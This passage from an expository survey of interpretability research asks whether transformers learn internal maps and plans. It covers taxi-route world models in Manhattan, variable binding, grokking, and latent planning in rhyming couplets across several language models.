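The strongest case against an internal map came from models trained on taxi routes. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a graph of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. They turned routes through it into text that gave the origin, the destination and then a direction for each move, such as "N" or "SW". They trained three transformers to predict the next direction, one on shortest routes, one on shortest routes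 through maps with altered street lengths, and one on 91 million random walks.

All three models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their top predictions were legal turns, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection more than 90% of the time. But a model can predict single turns well without tracking its location accurately, because many intersections allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues therefore also tested longer stretches. If two routes lead to the same intersection and share a destination, any continuation possible after one is possible after the other. The random-walk model treated such routes alike only about half the time.

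Vafa and colleagues next drew the map that the model's routes implied. Starting from the real intersections, a program added whatever streets it needed to account for each generated route. The random-walk model's map contained streets running in impossible directions and others that would need flyovers over other streets. To test whether occasional slips in using an accurate map could explain this, they added random errors to correct routes at the model's own error rate. The map drawn from those routes looked much more like Manhattan.

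A test with detours seemed to confirm the diagnosis. At each move, there was a 75% chance that the researchers would replace the model's choice with the legal turn to which it had given the lowest probability. The random-walk model then completed about half of its routes, and the other two completed none. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map. On this reading, the models relied on loose rules that failed when they were forced off their route.

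### The map inside the taxi model

In September 2026, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas examined the internal activations of the same random-walk model in *World Modeling in Transformers* and came to a different conclusion. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the average over all intersections. They used the resulting direction as the intersection's feature. On held-out rides, the feature closest to the model's activations at layer 18 of 48 identified the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

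To find out whether the model uses these features, they tried to "teleport" the taxi. They chose two intersections, X and T, that were each one move from the destination but in different directions. When the taxi reached X, they changed the activations h at layer 11 to

h + 1.5 u(T) − 1.5 u(X)

where u(T) and u(X) are the features for the two intersections. If the model uses the features to locate the taxi, it should now choose the move that leads from T to the destination, even though the text still places the taxi at X. In a trial with 200 such pairs it did so 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the researchers used the features of random intersections and never without an edit. In the full test, teleportation worked at least once for 99.3% of the intersections where it was possible, and more than half the time for 94%.

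A map also needs the streets between places, so Beckmann and colleagues looked for those too. They trained a probe for each direction to predict, from the model's activations during a ride, which intersection the taxi would reach if it went that way. On intersections left out of training, the probes' predictions among more than 4,500 options were correct in 89% of cases, including for moves the taxi didn't take. In a separate test, the researchers injected an intersection's feature and gave the model a direction. For 77% of streets, the feature that then increased most was the one for the correct next intersection.

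The model needs something else to choose between legal moves, and Beckmann and colleagues call it a goal compass. They sorted moments from many rides into 16 groups by the direction of the destination and averaged the activations in each, after correcting for the taxi's position. They combined the averages into two axes:

v₁ = Σ cos(θ) μ(θ) and v₂ = Σ sin(θ) μ(θ)

Here θ is the direction of a group's destination and μ(θ) is the group's average. These axes define a plane in the activations, and the angle within it gives the bearing to the destination, with a typical error of 18°. When the researchers set this angle themselves, the taxi headed in the direction they chose, with the same typical error.

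Removing the compass cut the share of rides that reached destinations 18 to 32 moves away from 94% to 23%, but over 99% of moves were still legal. Removing a random plane of the same size had no noticeable effect on these long rides. Without the compass, the model could still follow the streets but had mostly lost the ability to head for a destination. Some rides probably still arrived by wandering, since the taxi had up to 128 moves.

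### Why a good map produces bad routes

The model represents more than 4,500 intersections in a small part of its activations, so their features overlap. A signal for one intersection also activates the closest other feature at about two thirds of that strength. This usually does no harm, but when the signal for the taxi's true position is weak and there is other activity in the same part of the network, the wrong intersection can become the most active. The model may then choose a turn that is legal at that intersection but not where the taxi is.

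Beckmann and colleagues found that this happens mostly on rides unlike those in training. A typical training route began 9 moves from its destination, while a typical route in the map-drawing test began 32 moves away. The signal is especially weak when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has 20 or more to go. Such moments make up 0.1% of ordinary rides and 5.4% of the test rides, but account for 57% of the rides that ended in an illegal turn. The model's errors cluster in a few unusual situations and often match the exits of a different intersection. Because they aren't random, they weaken the control in which Vafa and colleagues added random errors.

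The same weakness explains much of the failure to treat two routes alike. In every pair that Beckmann and colleagues inspected, including the 94 that failed the test, the model had the right position at the end of both routes. The errors came later, in the long continuations. When the researchers kept the routes fixed and moved the destination further away, the score fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

If the model has a good map but loses its place on it, telling it where it is should help. Beckmann and colleagues added the feature for the true intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. These are substantial gains from a change that gives the model no new information about the streets. But the researchers had to supply the correct position, and more than a quarter of the detour rides still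 failed. The experiment supports the claim that the map is usable, but it doesn't show that losing track of position causes every failure.

The two papers partly answer different questions. Vafa and colleagues asked whether the model's output is consistent with a single map and found that it isn't, which matters to anyone using it for directions. But inconsistent output doesn't show that the model has only loose rules, because a system with an accurate map can still track its position incorrectly. Long routes are even weaker evidence of loose rules. This model learned from random walks, so its routes are nearly four times the shortest length. Beckmann and colleagues cut that to 1.26 times by pushing the model's activations in a single direction, and only slightly fewer rides reached their goal.

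### Training for a goal can leave a worse map

Good routes can also be misleading evidence of an internal map. On ordinary trips, 97% of the routes from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible, a higher share than wandering walks could give. Yet Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 13% of intersections in their tests of this model, and it never completed a route with forced detours. For the model trained on altered street lengths, they could identify 17%. Both models had a working compass, with errors of about 25°. They came closer to having a compass without a map, so the original verdict largely holds for them. However, a trained probe reads the shortest-route model's position much more accurately than the averaged features do, so some of the difference lies in how the model stores its position.

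The amount of training doesn't explain the gap, since the model trained on altered street lengths was as large as the random-walk model and processed nearly twice as many tokens. Random walks visit unusual places and reach the same place by many routes, so keeping track of position helps predict them. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games could handle forced changes to its moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately.

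Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) saw this in a smaller setting in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*. Their transformers moved around four-by-four grids whose squares had new random names each time, so a model had to learn each layout from the walk in its prompt. A model trained to find shortest routes always succeeded when the prompt showed its usual 16-square tour of the grid, but always failed when the tour was any other length. A model trained on random walks predicted valid moves on larger grids with 98% accuracy.

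The random-walk model also had a heuristic. After only two or three steps, it strongly favoured going back the way it had come, which is always a valid move. Its accuracy then dropped from 100% to 71% at around 11 steps and recovered to over 96% beyond 30, by which point the preference for turning back had almost gone. Baumgartner and colleagues erased the record of past directions at different depths in the network and showed that simple there-and-back paths depend on the first two layers, while longer loops need a representation of position that is complete only by layer 8. The heuristic therefore comes before the map within a single prompt and within a single pass through the layers, but the experiment used a fully trained model, so it doesn't show which the model learned first.

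In the story of the baby and the juice, the baby learns what is in the room by prediction and only later uses that knowledge to get a reward. Similarly, the grid and street models formed better maps when trained to predict aimless movement than when trained on efficient routes. Models trained on efficient routes needed to learn less about what lay off those routes.

### A rough direction before an exact position

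To see the order of learning, Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller model on the random walks and tested it at twelve checkpoints. Five of them show the pattern:

| Training steps | Intersections whose exact set of legal exits the model represents | Compass error (chance is 90°) | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Long rides with no illegal turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 38.6% | 32.9° | 3.8% | 2.9% |
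| 1,500 | 86.8% | 24.6° | 8.8% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 99.4% | 19.4° | 71.1% | 48.5% |
| 45,000 | 99.4% | 19.1° | 97.6% | 87.0% |
| 300,000 | 98.8% | 18.3° | 99.6% | 95.0% |

By step 1,500 the model represented the legal exits of most intersections and represented compass directions fairly well, but it seldom represented its exact location. Its features first grouped intersections with the same exits and later distinguished the intersections within each group. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) reports a similar progression from coarse to fine in a chess-playing transformer. In one puzzle tracked through training, the model first learned to move only its own pieces. Across many boards, it learned to produce one legal move before it could identify every legal move.

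Part of the gap in the taxi model comes from how Beckmann and colleagues measured it. They read the legal exits from an average over many visits to an intersection, which removes noise, while the model had to identify its position on single visits. There are also only 104 different sets of exits to tell apart, compared with more than 4,500 intersections. With a looser standard of 50% accuracy, the model could identify 97% of intersections by step 5,000. The order still holds, but the delay is shorter than the table suggests and was measured in a single training run.

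This is some of the better evidence that models literally learn heuristics first, because the model relied on a heuristic, treating all intersections with the same exits alike, before it had an accurate map. The groups remained visible after the model had learned to tell their members apart, which hints that the map was built on them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), a later paper led by Vafa, tests for world models by examining how models generalise from small new datasets, and treats such grouping as evidence against a world model. Beckmann and colleagues argue that grouping can exist alongside a real map and even protect it, because a model that confuses two intersections with the same exits will still make a legal turn. They suggest that the later abilities may build on the early ones, but they didn't test this, for example by preventing the groups from forming.

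The model developed its compass, which tracks the direction of the destination, before it had an accurate map. This fits less well with the idea that learners start with rules that ignore outcomes and add goals later, since information about the destination should then have appeared late. The compass didn't need an accurate map because the taxi's rough location in Manhattan is enough to tell whether the destination lies north or south.

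Following a compass is goal-guided, because a different destination leads to different turns, but it doesn't require comparing future routes. A driver who can see a church tower across town can take whichever street points towards it. She will usually reach the church, but she will also drive down a dead end if it points the right way. The taxi model may be able to do more, since it represents where each exit leads, at least one move ahead. Beckmann and colleagues didn't test whether it links these moves together to compare routes.

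## A small transformer that learns to trace variables

The clearest recorded case of a network learning a heuristic and then a general procedure comes from a much simpler task than driving through Manhattan. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a transformer to read short programs and give the value of one variable. They saved checkpoints throughout training and traced how the model reached its answers at each one.

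Every program has 17 lines. Sixteen of them set a letter equal to a digit or to an earlier letter, and the last asks for one letter's value. To find it, the model has to follow a chain of one to four assignments. The program also contains distractors, other chains that run alongside the right one or branch off it. The model has 12 layers and 37.8 million weights. It started from random weights and trained only on 450,000 of these programs and their answers.

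### One program, two methods

Here is a shortened program of the same kind:

```
1  k = 4
2  m = k
3  p = 9
4  r = p
5  t = m
6  w = r
7  #t:
```

The last line is a query for the value of t. A model with the rule "take the number on line 1" outputs 4. A model that follows the chain goes from t to m (line 5), from m to k (line 2) and from k to 4 (line 1), so it also outputs 4. If the query is for w instead, the chain runs from w to r to p to 9, so the correct answer is 9, but the rule still gives 4.

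### Three phases of training

Up to step 800, the model got about 12% of programs right, little better than guessing among ten digits. It had learned little more than that the answer is a digit.

The second phase, from step 1,200 to step 14,000, began with a jump in accuracy to 56%. The model was now right on more than 90% of programs with the answer on line 1 and about 65% of those with the answer on line 2. Wu and colleagues attribute this to two heuristics: take the number on line 1, or take the number on line 2 if there is one. The model must also have had some way of choosing between them, because always taking the number on line 1 would have failed on nearly all the programs with the answer on line 2.

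A second transition began around step 14,000. In the third phase, from step 34,000 to the end of training at step 105,400, accuracy reached 99% and then passed 99.9%, regardless of where the answer was or how long the chain was. Six training runs with different random starting points all went through the same three phases. Another model, trained without 10% of the letter-and-digit combinations, learned at almost the same pace and handled the missing combinations, so memorisation doesn't explain the result.

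### How the answer travels through the network

To see which method the model was using, Wu and colleagues made a second version of each program with a different number at the end of the chain, such as 7 instead of 9. They patched activations from the model's run on the changed program into its run on the original, one token and one layer at a time, and noted which patches changed the answer from 9 to 7.

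The two methods move the answer through the finished model differently. When the answer is on line 1 and the chain has several steps, it reaches the final colon right after the first layer, too early for the model to have followed the chain. In most other programs, the number moves along the chain. When the program above asks for w, the 9 on line 3 should pass to the "p" on line 4, then to the "r" on line 6, and then to the "w" in the question. Most of this happens between layers 6 and 10, and attention heads in layer 11 bring the number to the colon. One head in layer 8 handles both the second and third steps of a chain, which suggests that the model reuses one operation rather than applying a separate rule for each chain length.

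Repeating the test on earlier checkpoints showed when each method developed. Chain-following appeared first in one-step programs, where it was strong by step 60,000. It developed later in two-step programs, and later still and more weakly in longer ones. The line-2 heuristic faded after the second phase, but the line-1 heuristic remained. On programs with the answer on line 1, changing the activations at the colon after the first layers still changed the answer more than 80% of the time.

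Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the early heuristics and overrides them only when necessary. Tests on unfamiliar programs support this. The model stayed accurate on programs of 2 to 25 lines if the answer was on line 2 or later, but if it was on line 1, accuracy fell sharply for programs shorter than 14 lines or longer than 17. The model could also follow chains of up to 13 steps, beyond the four it had trained on, but again did worse when the answer was on line 1. If the model followed the chain every time, we would not expect it to fail on those programs in particular.

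The study is strong evidence that heuristics can come first. It is only weak evidence that the later procedure is made out of them, though "on top of" can suggest this. The heuristic and the procedure are both in the network, and each handles some of the programs. But the heuristic works mainly in the first layer and the procedure in layers 6 to 11, and Wu and colleagues didn't show that the procedure uses any part of the heuristic. They could test this by training a model on programs where the line-1 heuristic doesn't help and seeing whether the model still learns to follow chains.

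Following a chain is also not planning. The model has no alternatives to choose between and no outcome to bring about, and its answer is the next token, which Hanna and Ameisen's definition rules out. Planning would be more like tracing several roads on a map and taking the one that leads home, whereas the model traces a single road to see where it ends. The model also doesn't seem to keep a full record of the program. Simple probes could read only 31% of the variables' current values from its activations, although simple probes also failed on Othello-GPT until researchers looked for the right kind of information.

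### Why the line-1 heuristic came first

The heuristic often worked because of how Wu and colleagues generated their programs. Line 1 always contained a digit, because there was no earlier letter to refer to. Each later line had a 70% chance of referring to an earlier letter, and the generator chose which chain to extend with a probability proportional to the cube of its length. A chain of three assignments was therefore 27 times as likely to grow as a chain of one. Chains that began on the first lines could start growing sooner, so they tended to become the longest. The generator was also more likely to choose a letter from a long chain for the question.

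As a result, the number on line 1 was often the answer, especially when the chain was long. During the second phase, the model did better on programs with long chains than on one-step programs, the opposite of what we would expect if it were learning to follow chains.

The heuristic is probably also easier to learn. A single attention head that copies a number from a fixed position improves the answers immediately. Following a chain takes several heads in successive layers, and most of them help little until the others work.

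The training data affected whether the models learned to trace variables. In early experiments with simpler programs, they solved the task with other shortcuts instead, such as picking the number at the end of the longest chain. Wu and colleagues introduced the cubic weighting to block that shortcut by creating several long chains, but the weighting also made the first lines a good guess.

They didn't test whether other training data could reverse the order. If the answers were spread evenly over the 16 lines, the line-1 heuristic would do little better than guessing, and the model might learn one-step chains first and then longer ones. It might equally find another, unforeseen shortcut. Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026), in *Logic Before Language*, show that early training data can at least change how quickly a model learns. They trained a small language model on formal logical derivations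 before any ordinary text, and it then reached 80% accuracy on a set of language tasks with 36 billion fewer tokens of text. They didn't examine whether the model learned fewer heuristics along the way.

*Assign and Add* (2026) comes closer to showing one mechanism built from another. Its small transformer does addition that wraps around at a fixed total, as hours do on a clock. It learned to add plain numbers first and later to look up variables and add their values. In a simplified mathematical version, once attention picks out the numbers to be added, training on sums with one variable extends the mechanism for adding plain numbers to looked-up values. However, the earlier skill was a correct procedure, not a heuristic.

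### Simple statistics before complex ones

Many kinds of neural networks learn the simple regularities in their data before the complex ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found that image classifiers first rely on averages and on how pairs of values vary together, and only later on finer structure. *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) extended this finding to language models.

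Belrose and colleagues generated two kinds of nonsense text. In one, each token appeared as often as in the training data but in random order. The other also preserved the frequency of each pair of adjacent tokens. They measured how well Pythia checkpoints predicted each kind. Error was lowest early in training for the first kind and slightly later for the second, both between about steps 64 and 256. The models then got worse at both until around step 1,000, presumably because their predictions had begun to reflect the structure of real text. All this happened long before step 23,000, where Nikankin and colleagues' study of Pythia's arithmetic begins.

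The pattern also appears in models other than Pythia and in designs other than transformers. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined 1,418 checkpoints from models with three designs. In all of them, predictions first tracked the frequency of single words, then of pairs, and then of sequences of up to five words. These frequencies and each word's similarity in meaning to the preceding words together explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words.

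Any good model's predictions will track word frequency, because common words are more likely to come next, so that figure doesn't mean that the models consist almost entirely of heuristics. The change over time is more informative. As predictions moved closer to the statistics of longer sequences, they moved away from those of single words and pairs, and this move away was largest in the larger models.

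### Memorising before generalising

Some networks memorise their training examples long before they find the general rule. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this delayed generalisation in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer on half of all division problems in arithmetic that wraps round at 97. It answered the training problems almost perfectly within 1,000 steps but needed nearly a million steps to do as well on the other half.

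*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains what happens during the delay. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on addition that wraps round at 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. The trained network represents numbers as angles and adds them by rotation, much like the Clock method that Kantamneni and Tegmark later proposed for language models. Knowing this, they could remove the rotations' contribution at each earlier checkpoint and measure how much worse the network did on the training problems.

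For the first 1,400 epochs (passes through the training data), removing the dials did no harm, because the network was relying on memorised answers. From then until about epoch 9,400, removing them did more and more harm, which shows that the general method was forming even though accuracy on new problems barely moved. The network dropped its memorised answers and became accurate on new problems only in the next phase, which lasted until epoch 14,000.

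Grokking therefore ends differently from variable tracing, where the line-1 heuristic stays in use. Nanda and colleagues attribute the clean-up to weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks the network's weights and so favours solutions that need less total weight. Wu and colleagues set weight decay ten thousand times lower, which may be one reason their early heuristic survived. The heuristic also needed little weight, unlike a store of thousands of separate sums, and it was often right. Grokking is imperfect evidence for the heuristics-first picture because memorised answers don't help with new problems and so don't count as heuristics.

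Grokking on this scale also depends on small, artificial datasets. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) looked for it in the pretraining of a large language model and found no single moment when the model began to generalise on all kinds of problems at once. But within groups of related examples, performance on new problems tended to improve only after the model had stopped getting better at the training text.

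### When the general solution comes first

Changing the size of the network can remove the memorising phase. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, treat grokking as a race between two processes. To time memorisation alone, they trained small transformers on problems with random answers, which have no rule to find. The number of epochs needed was roughly

T ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f)

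where f is the amount of information in the data divided by the amount the network can store. Memorising takes fewer than 40 epochs when the data would fill a tenth of the network's capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. Larger networks also find the general rule faster, but the gain is smaller. A small network therefore tends to find the rule before it has had time to memorise, while a large one memorises first.

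More data also shortens the delay. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found that doubling the number of training examples brought generalisation about four times sooner, while doubling the network's width made little difference. The order of the examples can matter too. LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, trained networks on the same 0.3% of the possible sums, reshuffling the examples every epoch for some networks and keeping a fixed order for others. With reshuffling, accuracy on new sums was still 0.30% after 5,000 epochs, but with either of two fixed orders it reached 99.5% within 660 epochs. The networks trained in a fixed order also skipped the memorising phase.

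In other experiments, networks generalise first and memorise later. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers to predict the next ball drawn from an urn. One method is to count the colours drawn so far, which works for any urn. Another is to identify which training urn the balls came from and recall its exact mix, which is more accurate but works only for urns seen in training. With a moderate number of training urns, the networks counted first and later switched to recall. The researchers explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and complexity, in which networks use the simpler method, counting, until enough training has made the extra accuracy of recall worth its complexity.

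On this account, a network should learn a heuristic first when that is the simplest thing that helps, as the line-1 rule was, and a general method first when that is simpler. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found both patterns in one task. Their networks predicted sequences in which each item depended on the one before. All of them began crudely, by counting how often each item had appeared. Networks trained on a few kinds of sequence then memorised them, while those trained on many learned a general method based on pairs of items. Networks trained on an intermediate number learned the general method but later switched to memorisation.

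A network that replaces a general method with stored answers can even reuse parts of that method. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, gave a two-layer transformer two labelled handwritten characters and asked it to label a third. The network first learned to find the matching character and copy its label, which worked even if it had never seen that character paired with that label. Later it came to rely on the labels it had stored during training.

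The researchers put the finished network's second layer into earlier checkpoints. Checkpoints from after the first method had formed behaved almost as before. Both methods therefore used the same second layer, and the switch happened in the first layer. The variable-tracing study lacks this kind of evidence for reuse, but in this network the flexible method came first. The network also didn't always abandon that method. It kept copying from the examples when one of the two labelled characters was the same image it had to label.

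## Rhyming couplets: does the model choose the last word first?

The second line of a rhyming couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first. A poet can choose the last word before she starts the line and write towards it, or she can start writing and look for a rhyme when she reaches the end. Researchers call the second method improvisation.

Couplets suit the study of latent planning because the rhyming word comes several tokens after the line break, so a plan can shape the words in between. One-step arithmetic leaves no room for this. The first line also fixes the sound of the rhyme but not the word, so researchers can change the planned word and see whether the rest of the line changes to fit it.

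A model could improvise with heuristics alone. Some features would raise the scores of words with the right sound, others would do the same for words that fit the meaning, and the model would choose the word with the highest combined score. Llama's neurons select the answer to a subtraction problem in much the same way.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "rabbit"

Lindsey and colleagues expected Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose addition they had also traced, to improvise its rhymes. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They mapped the circuit that produced "rabbit" and found important parts of it active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

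In the circuit, features at "it", the last word of the first line, activate features for its rhyme. These activate features for words that could end the next line, including "rabbit" and "habit". Several words later, the "rabbit" features help activate other features that make the model write "rabbit".

To test this, the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, and the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. In another experiment, they suppressed both candidates and boosted a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They tried this at different positions, and it changed the last word only at the line break.

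The words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning than the rhyme itself. The researchers mapped the circuit for the word "like" and found that it included the same "rabbit" features. Those features activated others for comparisons, which favour phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model dropped the comparison and wrote a phrase that leads naturally to "habit". The same representation therefore causes both the ending and suitable words before it, as Hanna and Ameisen's definition of backward planning requires.

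Lindsey and colleagues then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about the moon's "gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, it wrote that the moon lit the path of "a lone white rabbit". Neither injected word rhymes with "light", but the model still wrote a sensible line leading up to it.

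The 70% figure measures how often the model follows a plan researchers inserted, not how often it makes its own. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, their tools may have missed the features, or the model may have improvised. Claude 3.5 Haiku is proprietary, so outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on it and have had to look for the same mechanism in open models.

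### Changing the rhyme in 23 open models

The broadest search is by Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, who tested 23 models with 1 billion to 32 billion weights. They didn't look for individual features. Instead, they collected first lines for ten groups of rhyming words and averaged each model's activations at the end of the lines in each group. To switch a couplet from one rhyme to another, they added the vector

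v = 1.5 × (average for the new rhyme − average for the original rhyme)

to the activations at a single token. This was either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. The model then wrote the second line as usual.

When the researchers steered the models towards a new rhyme, most ended the line in it about as often as they normally produced a correct rhyme. The earlier words in the line often changed too. After a first line ending in "a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words that rhyme with "night", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

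Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in the second line prepare for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. "Soaring above bathed in a golden" suggests "light" even to someone who hasn't seen the first line. All 23 models supplied a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering did about as well as ordinary ones. The researchers concluded that implicit planning, their name for latent planning, is universal and exists even in models with 1 billion weights.

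That conclusion is probably too strong, because topic could explain part of the result. First lines that end in "night", "light" or "bright" tend to be about similar things, and a second line on the same topic will often make "light" a likely ending even if the model never planned it. Steering doesn't remove this problem, since a vector averaged over such lines may encode their topic as well as their sound. The test shows that the words fit the ending, but this could happen without planning.

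### Qwen-3 mostly looks back for the rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen tested more strictly whether a planned rhyme word influences the words before it, and found little of this backward planning. They gave Qwen-3 models 985 first lines on varied topics. The 14-billion-parameter model completed about 60% of the couplets with a full rhyme, or about 80% counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

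They then found the features that represent the rhyme's sound at the end of the first line, suppressed them, and boosted those from a couplet with a different rhyme. The 8-billion and 14-billion models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the early representation influences the ending. The words in between also changed more than sampling randomness could explain.

But the new words that steering produced didn't make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the steered models finish each. The models produced the new rhyme equally often from either line. Without steering, they finished the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

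The circuit explains why. The larger Qwen-3 models begin the second line with little planning. Towards the end of the line, features that detect an approaching line ending activate and direct attention back to the end of the first line. This carries the rhyme sound forward, and the model picks a matching word. When the researchers boosted the line-ending features near the start of the line, most of the models rhymed more than two tokens early. Sometimes they kept rhyming, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

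Looking back for a sound to match when the line is nearly over is closer to a heuristic than to a plan. The model follows a rule that depends on its position in the line, and it usually produces a rhyme without planning how the sentence will end.

In a few couplets, however, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active in the 14-billion-parameter model before it wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen steered the models by boosting such features while they continued children's stories. In one story, a girl had seen a cat and started to follow it, but with the "night" feature boosted, she "saw a cat in the night". Only about 10% of the 14-billion-parameter model's steered continuations made sense, contained the chosen word and had adapted the words before it. The plans also covered short phrases rather than whole lines.

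Hanna and Ameisen's test deletes the first line, so it can detect even a slight fit between the words and the ending. The missing-word test used by Maar and colleagues keeps the first line and the steering, which already strongly favor the new rhyme, so it detects an effect only if the lead-up makes that rhyme even more likely. Weak backward planning could therefore pass the first test and fail the second, although the first test might also be detecting topic.

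### Information at the line break that most models don't use

Claude's "rabbit" features were active at the line break, so Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, examined that position in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. First they trained probes to predict the rhyming word, which came about eight tokens later on average. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than a guess based on word frequency. In couplets, probes at the line break did much better than such a guess, and better than probes at the first words of the second line. The advantage over those later positions generally grew with model size.

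Ma and Rui tested whether the models use this information by patching activations between couplets with different rhymes. One first line ended in "a sudden sense of fright" and its partner in "a sudden sense of fear". If activations copied from the "fear" version make the model end the other couplet with "appear", the model is using rhyme information in those activations. The table gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when the researchers replaced the activations in every layer at one position.

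| Model | Patching the last word of the first line | Patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the line break. Patching a single layer there had its largest effect at layer 33 of 62, where it redirected 63% of completions (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). In the same model, patching the last word before the line break worked well in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. The model apparently copies the rhyme from that word to the line break at about that depth. The 63% comes from only five pairs of couplets, and results for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%.

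Ma and Rui traced the copying to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any single head had no measurable effect. When they patched only the information these five heads carry from the last word to the line break, 57% of completions used the new rhyme. This was about nine tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the line break. Patching randomly chosen sets of heads had no effect.

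Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a strong effect in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B. But when they stopped later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the line break, the model could still rhyme by using the last word before it. Its rhyming broke down only when they blocked both positions. The line break is therefore a second place where the model stores the rhyme, but the model can rhyme without it.

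In the other models, the rhyme information at the line break may be a by-product of attention. The line break attends to the word just before it, so some information about that word's sound ends up there whether or not the model uses it later. A probe can detect this information, but patching shows that these models take the rhyme from the word itself.

Changing the rhyme by intervening at the first line's last word is weak evidence of planning for a related reason. Replacing the activations for "fright" with those for "fear" is almost the same as changing the word in the poem. Any model that can rhyme should respond, including one that looks back for the rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line. Gemma-3-27B is more interesting because it moves information about the rhyme to a new position before writing the second line. But Ma and Rui scored only the final rhyme, so their experiment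 doesn't show whether the model had already chosen a particular word or wrote the line to suit it.

### Small models that decide at the last moment

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to Gemma-2-2B, which continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan only if it pointed to a specific later word and if subtracting it removed that word and changed both the next token and at least one token in between. No part of the circuit met these criteria. Some features responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab", and they combined to favour "habit" only when the model was about to write it. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude.

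In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (April 2026), Jacopin studies how such a decision reaches the output once the model has made it. He uses "prolepsis" for a pattern in which a network commits to an answer in its early layers, attention heads carry the commitment onwards and no later layer corrects it. In one test, he gave Gemma 2 2B a poem whose third line ended in "about" and whose fourth line stopped just before its last word. He then suppressed the features for words that rhyme with "about" and boosted one for "around". Doing this at the final position raised the probability of "around" from about one in twenty million to 46%, while doing it at any earlier position had almost no effect.

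Jacopin then measured how the intervention changed the behaviour of the model's 208 attention heads. One head in layer 21 attended less to the position where he had intervened, while heads in layers 17 and 20 attended to it more. These shifts were about 13 times weaker when he boosted the new word without suppressing the old rhyme. He also tried to reverse the choice by injecting a contradictory feature in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the original strength, but the output didn't change. The measurements of attention in Gemma come from a single poem, so they suggest a route for the decision but don't show that the model generally uses it.

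The paper first presented this as a replication of the finding in Claude. A correction in July 2026 withdrew part of that claim because the line break had no effect, and the position that mattered was the last one before the rhyme. The model settles on the rhyme in an earlier layer than the output, but not several words ahead, so this isn't evidence that it chose the ending before writing the line.

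In September, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) extended the tests to four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion weights and let them write the whole line. Boosting a word at the line break usually made it the first word of the new line and did not change the rhyme. For one set of poems, this happened in 703 of 720 lines. This is probably because Jacopin selected features by the words they make the model output, so boosting them makes the model output a word immediately instead of storing it for later.

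That choice of features could have hidden a plan, so Jacopin also replaced all the activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines took the new rhyme, compared with 4 when he changed nothing, so these small models probably don't keep a plan at the line break. In Jacopin's view, the result limits where the finding in Claude applies but doesn't refute it.

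### A sound to match or a word to reach

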